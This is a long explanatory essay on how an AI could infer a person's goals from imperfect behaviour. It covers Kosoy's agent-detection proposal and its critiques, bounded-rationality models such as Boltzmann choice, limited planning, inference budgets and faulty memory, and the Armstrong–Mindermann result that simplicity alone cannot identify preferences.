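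Suppose Ana makes 30 choices between fruit and biscuits, and picks the fruit 24 times. Describing the goal of eating fruit takes 6 bits. If random policies toss a coin for each choice, about one in 1,400 would pick fruit at least 24 times, so $g$ is about 10 and the weight is 2¹⁰⁻⁶, or 2⁴. Under another utility function, Ana's goal is to eat fruit except on the six occasions when she chose biscuits, so she made no mistakes. Only one random policy in 2³⁰ would match all 30 choices, so $g$ is 30. But each exception takes about 5 bits to specify, and the rest of the description takes 10, for a total of 40. The weight is therefore 2³⁰⁻⁴⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰. The AI favours the simple goal by about 16,000 to 1, and attributes the six biscuits to limited skill instead of a strange goal.

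This depends on the mistakes being hard to summarise. If the six biscuits were exactly the choices Ana made late at night, "fruit by day, biscuits at night" might take only 14 bits. That description would have a weight of 2¹⁶, and the AI would conclude that she wants biscuits at night. That may be true, but if she is just too tired to resist them, the AI has mistaken a regular weakness for a preference.

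The result also depends on the balance between skill and simplicity. If each bit of $g$ counted double, the function that excuses everything would win, by 2²⁰ to 2¹⁴. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal that borrows Kosoy's formula, suggests setting this balance through experiments on simple agents. It also suggests counting very high values of $g$ against a utility function, because people are intelligent but not perfect.

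Coin-tossing policies cause trouble over longer periods. Consider a utility function that rewards doing exactly what Ana's brain would do. Its description is long but fixed in length, while its $g$ rises by one bit with every choice, so after enough choices it would score higher than any goal at which she sometimes fails. Kosoy therefore prefers to draw the random policies from a distribution that favours simple ones. A policy that takes $n$ bits to describe then turns up with probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so this utility function gains about as much from $g$ as it loses through its length.

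All this assumes that people have something like a utility function. Kosoy defends the assumption in her research overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). People who learn that they have been irrational often change what they do, which suggests to her that the irrationality comes from limited resources or noise and isn't part of what they want. She compares a person's values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though it has no exact definition, because nobody can say precisely which particles belong to the sun. Charlie Steiner would presumably answer that people should have a say in how the AI models them, and $g$ gives them none.

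### From agents to the user

The AI now has to pick its user out of all the agents it has found. PreDCA first looks for the AI's precursors, which are agents that could have followed some policy under which the AI would never have existed. An engineer who could have refused to write the code is a precursor. But if a hypothesis implies that she wrote it, supposing that she refused contradicts the hypothesis, and the test fails. Kosoy suggests also trying vaguer versions of the hypothesis, in the hope that some of them leave her decision open.

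The next step is classification, which partly guards against false hypotheses. An AI that favours simple hypotheses might believe that it lives in a simulation, because a simulator could give it a position in the universe that is easier to describe. It would then count whoever ran the simulation as a precursor and might adopt their goals. PreDCA discards any hypothesis in which some precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Kosoy thought a classifier could use $g$, the agent's computing resources and a rough model of the human brain, but she had no concrete plan for building one.

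By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation, and it relied more on cause and effect. In this version the AI starts up in a room with its user. The user can see everything the AI prints, and the AI can see much of what the user does through a camera, so each quickly affects the other. To measure such effects, the AI can suppose that it acts at random for a while, and calculate how much another agent's observations would reveal about those actions. The AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one agent close enough by this measure. Kosoy warns that a second agent in the room could lead to an AI version of *The Fly*, the film in which a scientist merges with an insect.

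These tests give mixed results for the insurance company's assistant. The company could have cancelled the project, so the company is a precursor if it counts as an agent. Ana might not be a precursor if she joined after the assistant was running. She does better than the company on closeness, because she reads the screen and the company learns what is on it only through people like her. But parts of her brain are just as close to the screen as she is. The AI would choose between Ana and those parts by comparing how agent-like they are, and Kosoy says she doesn't know how that comparison would turn out for humans.

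Finally, the AI assists the user by serving the utility function she had before it could influence her, so it gains nothing by changing what she wants. Because it has identified her with a program, it can also consider what she would do in situations she has never been in.

Superimitation means pursuing the user's goals better than the user does, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* identifies a problem with it. The AI can infer a utility function accurately only from someone who is very good at satisfying it, and such a person needs little help. With someone less skilled, errors in the inference might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater ability. Kosoy's most promising answer is to give the AI faster or more powerful computing than the user has. That would let the AI help more, but it wouldn't make a less skilled person's goals easier to infer.

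### Chess programs, thermometers and evolution

Things other than people also score well on $g$. *Finding Goals in the World Model* lists chess programs, thermometers and evolution as possible agents with simpler goals than ours and higher measured intelligence.

Suppose a thermometer can show 100 different values and gets 24 hourly readings right. A random display would match it with probability 100⁻²⁴, so $g$ is about 160 bits, compared with 10 for Ana's 30 snacks, even though the thermometer's goal takes only a few words to state. Favouring simple policies fixes this case, because "show the temperature" is among the simplest policies and would often turn up by chance. It helps less with a strong chess program, which takes much longer to describe and wins far more often than it would by chance.

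Something passes the precursor test if it could have behaved in a way that prevented the AI from existing. This rules out most chess programs, since no move they could have played would have stopped anyone from building the AI. Thermometers usually fail too. But a thermostat in the data centre passes, because it could have let the machines overheat before the AI was built. Evolution, if it counts as an agent, also passes, because without it there would have been no engineers.

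PreDCA would have to remove these candidates by classifying them as irrelevant or by detecting that they don't respond to what the AI prints. Evolution is far too slow to respond. A thermostat in the same room is harder to rule out, because a computer warms the air when it is working hard, and the thermostat responds to that heat. Its score on $g$ would have to fall below the threshold for an agent, and Kosoy admits that someone would have to set this threshold carefully.

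### Programs inside a neural network

The bridge transform needs hypotheses that explicitly relate physical states to the outputs of programs. Current AI systems have no such hypotheses. Their world models are neural networks, which consist of numbers adjusted to improve prediction. *Finding Goals in the World Model* tries to adapt Kosoy's ideas to a system like EfficientZero, a game-playing AI that plans with a learned world model of this kind.

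Designers train the world model on predictive accuracy alone. During training, an "Agentometer" searches the model for agents and uses a program that recognises the human operator to estimate her policy. A "Utiliscope" then applies the formula for $P(U)$ to turn this estimate into probabilities for her utility function. The designers attach an action selector only when the results are good enough. It searches for actions that lead to futures the operator would value. In principle, the AI could draw on everything the world model has learned about psychology and neuroscience, as well as on what it has seen her do.

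The proposal's inference was tried on a very small example, with short lists of possible utility functions, policies and environments. The agent in the example was separate from its environment, like Alexei, so the test didn't require finding it. The proposal has no method for a neural network, and describes it as unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the programs running in such a world model. The Agentometer also has to swap the operator's policy for random ones, which is impossible without knowing where in the network her policy is.

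They were also unsure which situations to test her in. If the AI uses its current beliefs about the world, it may have to judge someone who is about to die and can achieve little whatever she does. Starting from the beginning of her life seemed odd and hard to define. Weighting environments by simplicity would favour agents that do well in tiny, unrealistic worlds. The strawberry problem from the first section also applies here. The Utiliscope's utility functions are about the network's internal states, and the ones that are simple in those terms may be nothing like what a person wants.

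A reader asked why anyone who could interpret a network this well would still need a mathematical definition of an agent, since they could look for whatever becomes active when the AI talks to the operator or sees her on camera. The reader added that if the AI had stopped representing people as agents because it had found a better way to predict them, the Agentometer would presumably fail as well. The second point seems especially hard to answer, since the design trains the world model purely for accuracy. Kosoy's result about more detailed descriptions would help only if someone could first translate the network into one of her hypotheses.

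### Soto's objections and Kosoy's replies

Martín Soto's 2022 critique of PreDCA argued that the bridge transform finds every program whose output the world has information about, whether or not the program is running. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a mathematical theory and another searches for proof that there isn't one. Exactly one will succeed. If the world runs only the first, a different result from the second would still imply a different physical world, so the bridge transform finds the second program too.

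Kosoy accepts that programs with equivalent behaviour count as the same, so if one is an uploaded human, the other is too. Soto then described a program that simulates a person in a room who gets an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction. The program outputs only whether the person screamed, so a program that just searches for the contradiction could give the same output without simulating anyone. Kosoy replied that simulating a person involves many other computations, including everything the person does before and after the scream, and that the bridge transform would find those only where they are actually running. The test therefore seems to work for people, because a person does much more than produce one answer, but this reply doesn't resolve Soto's original example.

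Soto worried mainly that PreDCA still has to search an enormous space of hypotheses, some of which would lead it to the wrong user, and that a rough model of human psychology wouldn't be enough to exclude them. Kosoy answered that she no longer thought the psychological model was necessary. A convincing simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including the user's reactions to it, so a simulator can't make the user seem more distant than she really is. She also pointed out that cryptographers have protocols that withstand every attack within their assumptions, however many attacks there are. But her argument isn't yet a theorem, and she conceded that a simulation might contain only a crude copy of the user, which could fool the AI without registering as an agent. The theory might then need a definition of a rough agent.

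### Fates worse than death

Soto and several other readers also objected to the original theory's restriction on what an agent can want. Under its monotonicity principle, running more computations can never make things worse. Suppose Ana could have a pleasant experience, a terrible one, both or neither. If her utility function depends only on her own experiences, the theory requires her to like having both at least as much as having only the pleasant one, and to rank having neither last. Death would then be the worst possible outcome for her, whereas most people can easily imagine outcomes they would consider worse than death.

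The restriction exists because the bridge transform can show that a program is running but can't rule one out, since a closer look at the world might always reveal another computation. An agent that plans for the worst case could therefore never be sure that it had prevented a terrible experience. When a reader asked how the theory could model humans, Kosoy said she didn't know. An AI built on the theory might have ignored a user's wish that certain things never happen to anyone.

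Kosoy later called this by far the biggest problem with the theory. A non-monotonic version published in 2025 removes the restriction by allowing hypotheses in which a given program definitely isn't running. An AI that used it could represent Ana as preferring no experience to a terrible one.

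## How can a model of a person include human limits?

Kosoy's formula attributed Ana's six biscuits to limited skill but didn't identify what had limited her. A helper needs to know the cause, because someone who has forgotten her plan needs different help from someone who never had one. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational person of economic theory with one who has only the information and computing power that people actually have. This idea became known as bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers a wide range of theories, some about how people decide and some about how they should decide.

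Suppose Ana is playing chess and has a mate in five, which means she can force checkmate by her fifth move whatever her opponent does. She plays something else, and the game ends in a draw. An AI that assumed she was perfectly rational would have to conclude that she didn't want to win.

### Errors as noise

The usual way to avoid that conclusion is to suppose that people choose partly at random but favour better actions. Boltzmann rationality gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ as

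$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. Suppose two actions have $Q$ values of 2 and 1. When $\beta$ is 1, the person chooses the better one with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73. When $\beta$ is 3, that probability rises to e⁶/(e⁶ + e³), or 0.95. When $\beta$ is 0 she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she approaches perfect rationality.

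In this model, the more value an error loses, the rarer it is. If the options were worth 2 and 1.9, someone with a $\beta$ of 3 would choose the better one with probability only 0.57. Because every action has a nonzero probability, a single missed win can't prove that Ana wanted to lose.

In the Boltzmann model, $Q$ is the true value of an action, however hard that value is to work out. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) identifies this as the model's main weakness. A mate in two and a mate in five are both wins, so the model predicts that Ana will miss them equally often. A discount factor would make the slower win worth a little less, but the model would then explain her misses as a lack of interest in slow wins rather than difficulty finding them.

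Suppose that Ana looks only three moves ahead, so she reliably finds a mate in two and reliably misses a mate in five. She tries ten puzzles of each kind, and solves all the short ones and none of the long ones. Because she is right half the time, a Boltzmann model with a single $\beta$ fits best when it gives her a probability of one half on every puzzle. Her exact record then has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Under a model in which she does what the search limit predicts 95% of the time, the same record has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A modeller could make the Boltzmann model fit this record by using a lower $\beta$ for long puzzles, but would then have to explain separately why $\beta$ changes.

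Chess players seem to become gradually less accurate as they need to look further ahead, with no sudden drop at a fixed number of moves. Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, examined about 227 million endgame moves by nearly a quarter of a million experienced players on the chess site Lichess. Computers have solved endgames with up to six pieces, so the researchers knew whether each move won, drew or lost. Players chose a winning move less often when it led to a longer forced mate. In a separate experiment, nearly 4,000 players judged whether given moves were winning, drawing or losing, and their accuracy also fell with the length of the mate.

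Salant and Spenkuch also tested Simon's suggestion that people "satisfice", considering options one at a time and taking the first that seems good enough. Suppose a position has two winning moves and one becomes harder to evaluate. A satisficer will pass over the hard move more often and so play the other more. Someone who compares the moves and picks the best-looking one will play the other less, because noisier judgement sometimes makes the hard move look better than it is. The games fitted satisficing, and among players with at least 1,000 recorded choices, the data ruled out noisy comparison for more than 80%. So noise in how good each move looks would not be enough to describe these players, even if the noise grew with difficulty.

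### Planning a few steps at a time

One alternative is to limit the planning itself. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who searches for a while, picks a promising state, acts to reach it, and then searches again. She also replans if something unexpected happens. Her search budget, the number of states she can examine before acting, varies at random, with medium budgets more likely than very small or very large ones.

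The search itself is noisy too. The person considers state $s$ next with probability

$$P(s) \propto e^{-(c(s) + h(s,g))/\gamma}$$

where $c(s)$ is the cost of getting there, $h(s,g)$ is her rough guess at the remaining distance to goal $g$, and $\gamma$ controls the randomness. This has the same form as the Boltzmann formula, but the noise affects which possibilities she thinks about. Once she has a plan, she carries it out. Ana might overlook the mate because its first move gives away her queen and looks unpromising, and then play her chosen alternative without hesitation.

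The observer infers the goal by running this process in reverse, with a method called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After each observed step, it extends any plan that has run out, gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the step, and drops the weakest ones. It also tries new goals, and new plans that branch off where an old plan stopped matching the person's behaviour. Because the method assumes that the person plans only a few steps at a time, the observer can also plan only a few steps at a time, whereas with the Boltzmann model it has to work out the value of every action for every possible goal.

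Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this on gem puzzles like those in the first section, with three gems and keys that each open only one door. In one puzzle, the player picks up a key, walks on, then turns back for a second key, which she needs only for the blue gem. Human observers switched their guess to blue when she turned back, and so did the new method. The Boltzmann observer still favoured the yellow gem, because its model of random choice makes it fairly likely that a player will undo her last few steps for no reason.

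Over ten such paths, the new method's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average guesses of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann method. The Boltzmann method had an unfair advantage, because it could use the complete paths in advance to decide which states to study. Without this advantage, it took an average of 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 for the new method, and its guesses were no better than chance.

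The tests of accuracy are harder to interpret, because the researchers generated the imperfect paths with the same planning model that the observer assumed. A better test used paths from five people. Three quarters of the way through each path, the method's top guess was right 79% of the time in the gem puzzles, and 73% of the time in a task where the player stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. All these tests gave the observer a short list of possible goals, which it would not have outside a puzzle.

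### Slips, bad plans and misspelled words

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two kinds of mistake to those caused by limited search. A person may carry out her plan badly, as when Ana drops a piece on the wrong square. She may also briefly pursue a distorted version of her goal, such as a misremembered mating pattern. At each step in the model, the person has a small probability of acting at random and a small probability of switching to a similar goal or back to the original one.

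Someone who steps out of her front door and immediately turns back for her keys has probably made a slip. If she walks all the way to the bus stop first, she probably left without thinking about the keys, because getting that far through slips alone would take many in a row.

This can reverse what an observer concludes about a goal. In one gem puzzle, the player needs to collect two more keys to reach the red gem, but she uses her only key on the first door and gets stuck at the second. As soon as she opened the first door, people watching guessed that she wanted the red gem, although they could see that she would fail. Opening that door put the red gem out of her reach, so the Boltzmann model lowered the probability that she wanted red and raised it for yellow, the only gem she could still get. In the block task, a player who wanted "pear" stacked "paer". The Boltzmann model favoured "reap",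 because "paer" takes fewer steps to turn into "reap" than into "pear".

The full model's guesses correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 people in the gem puzzles and at 0.86 with those of 27 people in the block task. The Boltzmann model did slightly better on the gem puzzles that contained only slips. It also did well on the short-sighted plans in the block task, which Alanqary and colleagues attribute to the fact that those plans could usually be undone in one or two actions. Noise is therefore a reasonable model of small errors that people quickly correct, but a poor model of errors that are part of a plan.

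These correlations measure agreement with human observers, who may share the model's assumptions and still be wrong. People were also much better at guessing the goal than at explaining the error. When asked what had gone wrong in the block task, only 20% correctly identified a slip.

### Inferring how far someone looks ahead

Two players can have the same goal and very different limits, so the AI has to learn the limits of the particular person it is helping. Jacob and colleagues do this by treating the amount of computation behind each action as a hidden quantity, which they call a latent inference budget:

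$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_b p(b \mid \eta)\, \pi(a \mid s; R, b)$$

The last factor is the probability of an action if someone with reward function $R$ thinks for $b$ steps and then stops. The other factor describes how often this person or group uses each budget $b$. The symbol $\eta$ stands for the parameters the AI fits to their behaviour.

Suppose the AI thinks Ana is equally likely to look one, three or five moves ahead in chess puzzles. She finds a mate within that range with probability 0.95 and a longer one with probability 0.05. Ana solves a mate in two but misses a mate in five. The probability of this pair of results is 0.05 × 0.95 if she looks one move ahead, 0.95 × 0.95 if she looks three ahead, and 0.95 × 0.05 if she looks five ahead. The probability that she looks three moves ahead therefore rises from one third to 0.90, provided that she was trying to win both puzzles.

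Rerunning the person's reasoning for every possible budget would be slow. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using "anytime" algorithms, which can stop after any step and give their best answer so far. For example, a search that looks five moves ahead first looks one, two, three and four moves ahead. The AI can record the answer at each stage, so testing all the budgets takes no longer than testing the largest.

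The clearest result came from simulated walkers in a maze who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The budget model predicted 44% of their next moves correctly, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and recovered their budgets almost perfectly. But the researchers had used the budget model to generate the walks. Its advantage in prediction nearly disappeared with real people, who played a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the budget model identified the right colour from the description 84.0% of the time, and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann model, with 82.7% against 83.5%.

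In chess, the budget was the number of positions that a search program examined before choosing a move. The budget model predicted 44.17% of human moves. An alternative that varied how much players relied on the search, instead of how long the search was, predicted 43.77%, and a neural network that imitated people without searching predicted 42.06%. These differences are small, but the inferred budgets also grew with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, as expected if they measure how much people think. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to choose words by their literal meaning, while stronger ones sometimes considered how the listener would interpret them.

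So knowing Ana's budget does little to help the AI predict her next move, but it could still change what the AI does for her. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a walker who prefers one exit but goes to another when the route to the first is hard to find. An AI that knew the walker's budget could tell her which way to turn at the start. Similarly, an AI that knew Ana looks three moves ahead could show her the first two moves of a mate in five, leaving a mate in three that she could find herself.

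### Acting well on a faded memory

Looking further ahead doesn't help someone who starts from a false belief. In chess, a player may castle, moving her king and a rook together, only if neither piece has moved before, and the board doesn't always show whether they have. Suppose Ana can force checkmate in five moves by castling now, but she wrongly remembers having moved her king. She will reject castling however far ahead she looks.

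Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a person who makes good decisions based on a faulty memory. At each step, three things happen:

$$m_t \sim f_\theta(m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) \qquad \tilde b_t = P(s_t \mid m_t) \qquad \pi(a \mid \tilde b_t; \theta) \propto e^{\tau Q(\tilde b_t, a; \theta)}$$

First, the person adds her latest observation $o_t$ and action $a_{t-1}$ to her memory $m$. Some of this memory may then change or fade, at a rate set by the parameter $\theta$. Next, she applies Bayes' rule to what she now remembers to get a belief $\tilde b_t$ about the state of the world. Finally, she chooses an action with the Boltzmann formula, where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. The values $Q$ depend on $\theta$, so a forgetful person chooses actions that suit her forgetfulness.

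The researchers tried this with a simulated walker in a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm holds the reward, so the walker has to look at it, remember it and go to the matching arm. At every step, each stored sighting of the object disappears with probability $\theta$. With a perfect memory, the best policy is to look once and go straight to the right arm. When $\theta$ was 0.4, the walker stayed to look several times. Repeated looking helps because a single sighting survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or 0.22, while after four looks in a row, the probability that at least one sighting survives the same three steps is 0.40. When $\theta$ was 0.7, the walker set off, forgot, and went back to check. When $\theta$ was 1, it guessed without looking. An observer who ignored memory might think the walker was indecisive when $\theta$ was 0.7 and lazy when it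 was 1.

To help someone like this, the AI has to infer both how quickly she forgets and what she remembers now. Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter, which tracks several possible forgetting rates and, for each rate, a set of possible memories. Whenever the person acts, the filter fades each memory at its own rate, computes the belief that memory would produce, and calculates how likely the action is given that belief. Memories that make the action more likely gain weight, and so do their forgetting rates.

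Say the AI considers only two forgetting rates, 0.1 and 0.7, and finds them equally likely. The walker looks at the object, takes one step and turns back. Someone who remembers the object turns back with probability 0.05, and someone who has forgotten it does so with probability 0.8. At the lower rate, the probability of turning back is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.125. At the higher rate, it is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.575. The probability of the higher rate therefore rises to 0.82, and the probability that the walker has forgotten the object rises to 0.91.

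In simulations with eleven possible rates, the average error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100 steps. Similar rates could be hard to tell apart at first. In one run, 0.4 and 0.6 both remained plausible for some time because they led to similar actions. The simulated users' forgetting matched the filter's model of it, and the filter also had an exact model of the maze, so these results show what is possible when both models are correct.

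Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that already knew which arm was correct. At each step it could do nothing, remind the user of something she had seen, or recommend an action. Reminders carried a small penalty and recommendations a larger one. The assistant rarely interrupted users whose forgetting rate was 0.3 or less. For rates between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more reminders and some recommendations, often just before the user had to choose an arm. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on recommendations, since these users would forget a reminder almost immediately.

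The test used only simulated users, so the results depend on how the researchers assumed people would respond. These users believed every reminder but followed advice only when they were unsure what to do. Someone like Ana, who is confident that she can't castle, would presumably ignore advice to castle, so the assistant would have to correct her memory first. The maze test didn't cover this case, because its users could forget things but not remember them wrongly.

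### Rational, given the limits

The walker who goes back to check is making the best use of a bad memory. Computational rationality applies this idea to people generally by assuming that they choose as well as their limits allow. Resource rationality, a closely related approach, puts more emphasis on the time and effort that thinking takes. Ho and Griffiths explain that it looks for the best way to reach a decision given these demands, whereas classical theory considers only which decision is best. Resource rationality treats thinking as a series of mental actions that each take time or effort, the last of which is to stop thinking and act. A modeller can therefore describe thinking with another Markov decision process, in which the states are what the person has worked out so far.

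Suppose Ana needs 3ⁿ seconds to look n moves ahead, so three moves take 27 seconds and five take 243. A win is worth 10 points, and looking five moves ahead instead of three raises her chance of winning by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1 point. In a fast game where she loses 0.02 points per second, the extra 216 seconds would lose her 4.3 points, so she should stop at three. In a slow game where she loses 0.002 points per second, they would lose her only 0.43, so she should continue. Her search limit is therefore partly a choice, and it should change with the speed of the game, as it did in the budgets that Jacob and colleagues inferred.

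Ho and Griffiths describe a study that used this approach to predict where people look when choosing between three snacks. The model treats each moment spent looking at a snack as a noisy sample of how much the person would like it. People look longer at the snacks they value more, which the model explains as a good use of attention, because those are the snacks that matter to the final choice. *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies resource rationality to reading.

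Boltzmann rationality turns out to be a special case. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) explains that if people weigh the value of an action against the effort of choosing precisely, the best policy is partly random. One version adds a bonus for randomness to the expected value:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$$

The solution is the Boltzmann formula. With options worth 2 and 1 and a $\beta$ of 1, always choosing the better option scores 2, because it earns no bonus. Choosing it with probability 0.73 scores 2.31, from an expected value of 1.73 and a bonus of 0.58. The Boltzmann model therefore describes a rational person with a limit, but that limit is the effort of being precise once she knows what her options are worth, while Ana's difficulty is finding out what they are worth.

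### Can limits explain anything?

A modeller who can choose a person's limits freely can make any behaviour look optimal. If Ana misses a mate in two that she would usually find, the modeller could blame a lapse of memory, a tight limit on how many positions she could consider, or the unusual effort that thinking took. McGregor and colleagues showed that any behaviour is optimal in some imagined world, and inventing limits gives the modeller another way to make behaviour look optimal.

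A modeller can measure a person's limits separately and then test them on new tasks. If puzzles suggest that Ana looks three moves ahead, that limit should also predict which wins she misses in her games. If each further move takes her three times as long, she should need about nine times as long for a mate in five as for a mate in three. If she can't find the mate in five even with an hour on the clock, lack of time wasn't what stopped her. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025), a large study of online games, found that players think for longer when a chess engine indicates that thinking will help, and that they take into account the disadvantage of using up time. Thinking time therefore gives the modeller evidence about a player's limits that doesn't depend on which moves she chose.

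The philosopher Fleig-Goldstein (2026) adds a reason to start with as few limits as possible, which is that a model that assumes more rationality is easier to refute. A perfectly rational player would find every mate, so a single miss shows that Ana isn't perfectly rational. The modeller can use the pattern of her misses to identify a limit, work out what the best player with that limit would do, and compare that player with Ana again. If the modeller added every conceivable limit at the start, no data could contradict the model.

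By this standard, the evidence for inference budgets is fairly good, because the budgets varied sensibly with skill and time. Nobody has tested the memory model this way by comparing its forgetting rates with a real person's memory.

People also may not make the best use of their limited mental resources. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) proves that finding resource-rational minds is itself an intractable problem, so evolution can't be relied on to have given us such minds. Resource rationality can still help reveal what limits someone, but an AI shouldn't assume that every habit it observes is the best the person can manage.

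### Remind, search, wait or correct

In MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, Jacob suggested that an AI could step in when it expects a person to make a mistake, or adapt to their weaknesses. The right help depends on the cause of the mistake. If Ana worked out the mate during her opponent's turn and then forgot it, a reminder should be enough. If she never saw it, the AI should search further than she can and show her the first moves. If she thinks she can't castle, the AI should tell her that her king hasn't moved.

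Sometimes the AI should wait, because Ana may still be thinking or may be about to correct a slip on her own. But waiting helps only up to a point. In the simulations of *Pause before action* (2025), the benefit of more thinking levelled off while the penalty for thinking longer kept growing, so the net benefit peaked and then declined. To know when to stop waiting, the AI would need to estimate how quickly Ana's thinking improves her move.

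Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that even well-meant help can reduce people's autonomy, and that machines should not take our failures as evidence that we never wanted to succeed. A machine can also make the opposite mistake and treat a deliberate choice as a failure. Ana may have seen the mate in five but let the game go on because she is playing against her young nephew. If she takes the short mates because he would notice if she didn't, her moves will look just like those of someone who sees only three moves ahead.

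## When several models fit a person's behaviour, which should the AI use?

An AI could watch Ana play against adults to find out whether she missed the mate in five or was going easy on her nephew. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour has rival explanations that further observation can't tell apart. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't identify the right one.

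### Five explanations of a snack

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function $R$, which describes what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skills, biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function fit her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is her actual policy. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the AI already knows $\pi$, and therefore what she would do in every situation, so further observation can't help it choose between explanations that fit.

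Suppose Ana always eats fruit during the day and biscuits late at night. Here are five explanations that fit, and what an AI would do for her if it believed each one.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | How the AI would help |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit by day, biscuits at night | She takes what she wants most | Offer fruit by day and biscuits at night |
| Biscuits by day, fruit at night | She takes what she wants least | Offer biscuits by day and fruit at night |
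| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed routine | Anything would do |
| Fruit | She takes what she wants, except when she is tired | Hide the biscuits |
| Biscuits | She takes what she doesn't want, except when she is tired | Hide the fruit |

All five models predict the same snacks, so an AI could predict Ana's choices perfectly and still not know what to offer her.

The top three rows have a counterpart for every possible policy. Let $R_\pi$ be a reward function that gives 1 point for doing whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. A greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward, an anti-greedy planner $-p_g$ takes the one with the lowest, and an indifferent planner $p_\pi$ follows $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Then

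$$p_g(R_\pi) = \pi \qquad\qquad (-p_g)(-R_\pi) = \pi \qquad\qquad p_\pi(0) = \pi$$

The indifferent planner ignores its reward function, so it is compatible with any reward function, which means behaviour alone can't rule out any goal. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, and they compare it to Hume's point that we can't derive how things ought to be from a description of how they are.

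### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's surprising result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work for a person's behaviour. Like Kosoy, they measure an explanation's complexity by the length of its shortest program.

The simplest explanation that fits Ana consists of a planner and a reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces her policy, so a program for the policy need only be slightly longer than the explanation. A few more lines of code turn the policy into the greedy, anti-greedy or indifferent explanation, so each of these is at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Counting running time doesn't help much either, because the indifferent explanation runs about as fast as the policy itself.

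Reversing the signs also takes little code. To get from "Ana wants fruit but gives in when she is tired" to its opposite in the bottom row, a programmer adds a minus sign to the reward function and another to the planner, so the two explanations have nearly the same length. But under a rule that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, even a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. A simplicity rule might therefore prefer one explanation quite strongly, but which one could depend on the programming language, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the right one.

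The remaining step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that any explanation we would call reasonable is much longer than the silly ones, because it has to include our judgements about which actions are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to state the size of the error in every case. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another study some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. These findings don't prove the conjecture, but an AI that prefers shorter explanations would favour the silly ones even if the reasonable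 one were only slightly longer.

To narrow the choice further, the AI needs assumptions that observation can't supply, about which goals are likely or what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Boltzmann rationality is one. Kosoy's $g$ includes another by favouring goals that a person is good at achieving, which counts heavily against the idea that Ana wants the opposite of what she takes.

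### How much harm does a wrong assumption do?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, using a model of how the reward function leads to behaviour. No such model is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward function.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a small error in the model of a person's behaviour can lead to an enormous error in what the AI infers she wants. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter $\theta$ determines whether she likes low numbers or high ones. If she picks 0.9, an AI using the Boltzmann model concludes that she likes high numbers. But suppose that people who like very low numbers are a billion times more likely than the model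 implies to pick a number within a tiny distance of 0.9. If that distance is small enough, they still hardly ever do it, so the model describes them almost perfectly. Yet when someone does pick 0.9, by far the best explanation is that she likes very low numbers, the opposite of what the AI concludes.

This is contrived, since the quirk has to sit exactly where the observed choice happens to be. Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result for better-behaved models:

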